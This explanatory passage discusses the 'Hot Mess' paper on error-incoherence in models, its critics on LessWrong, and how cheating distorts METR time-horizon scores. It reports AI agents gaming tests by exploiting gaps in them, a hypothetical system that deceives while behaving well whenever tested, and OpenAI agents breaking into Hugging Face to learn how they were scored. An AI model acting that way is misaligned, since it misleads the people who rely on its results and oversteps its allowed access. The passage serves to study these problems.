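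Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they erred as inconsistently as smaller ones or more so, though this trend was noisy. Combining several answers reduced error-incoherence, and so did allowing more reasoning. Giving every run a larger reasoning allowance is different from one run happening to take longer than another, so the two can have different effects on error-incoherence.

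Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that their measure provides little evidence about this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, but it counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

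Error-incoherence is hard to interpret because, as the share of error due to variance, it can rise when bias falls or when variance grows. A model whose error consists of 10 units of squared bias and 10 of variance has an error-incoherence of 50%. If a better model reduces these to 1 and 9, error-incoherence rises to 90%. It also rises to 90% if squared bias stays at 10 and variance grows to 90, even though systematic error hasn't fallen.

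RobertM also points out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability. A model that can't do the chemistry may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, and the measure counts this as bias. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replies that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, and that a system that deceived people in pursuit of its own goal would show up as bias. That is true only if the tests detect the deception, because a system that behaved well whenever it was tested would produce no error to measure.

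In the comments on RobertM's post, the authors agree that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, but they stand by the result about longer tasks. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* disputes more of the paper, arguing that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions.

### Cheating on the test

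Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important. If a model learns in training to pursue a flawed score, it may pursue that score quite consistently. Their measure can miss this, because when a coding agent passes the tests by exploiting a gap in them, the score contains no error. An agent may also use a different trick in every run, so that its actions vary even though its aim stays the same.

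Cheating can greatly change how capable an AI agent appears in tests. The organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model.

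The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, so the scoring rule affects the result far more than a modest improvement in the model would. An owner who wants working software should count a cheated task as a failure, because passing the test was only a proxy for getting the work done, but someone who wants to know how far an agent can go to obtain a high score has a reason to count it as a success. Neither figure measures how often the model would cheat on ordinary work, where the tasks and checks are different.

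Agents can also go outside their task to find out how they are scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and in August METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.
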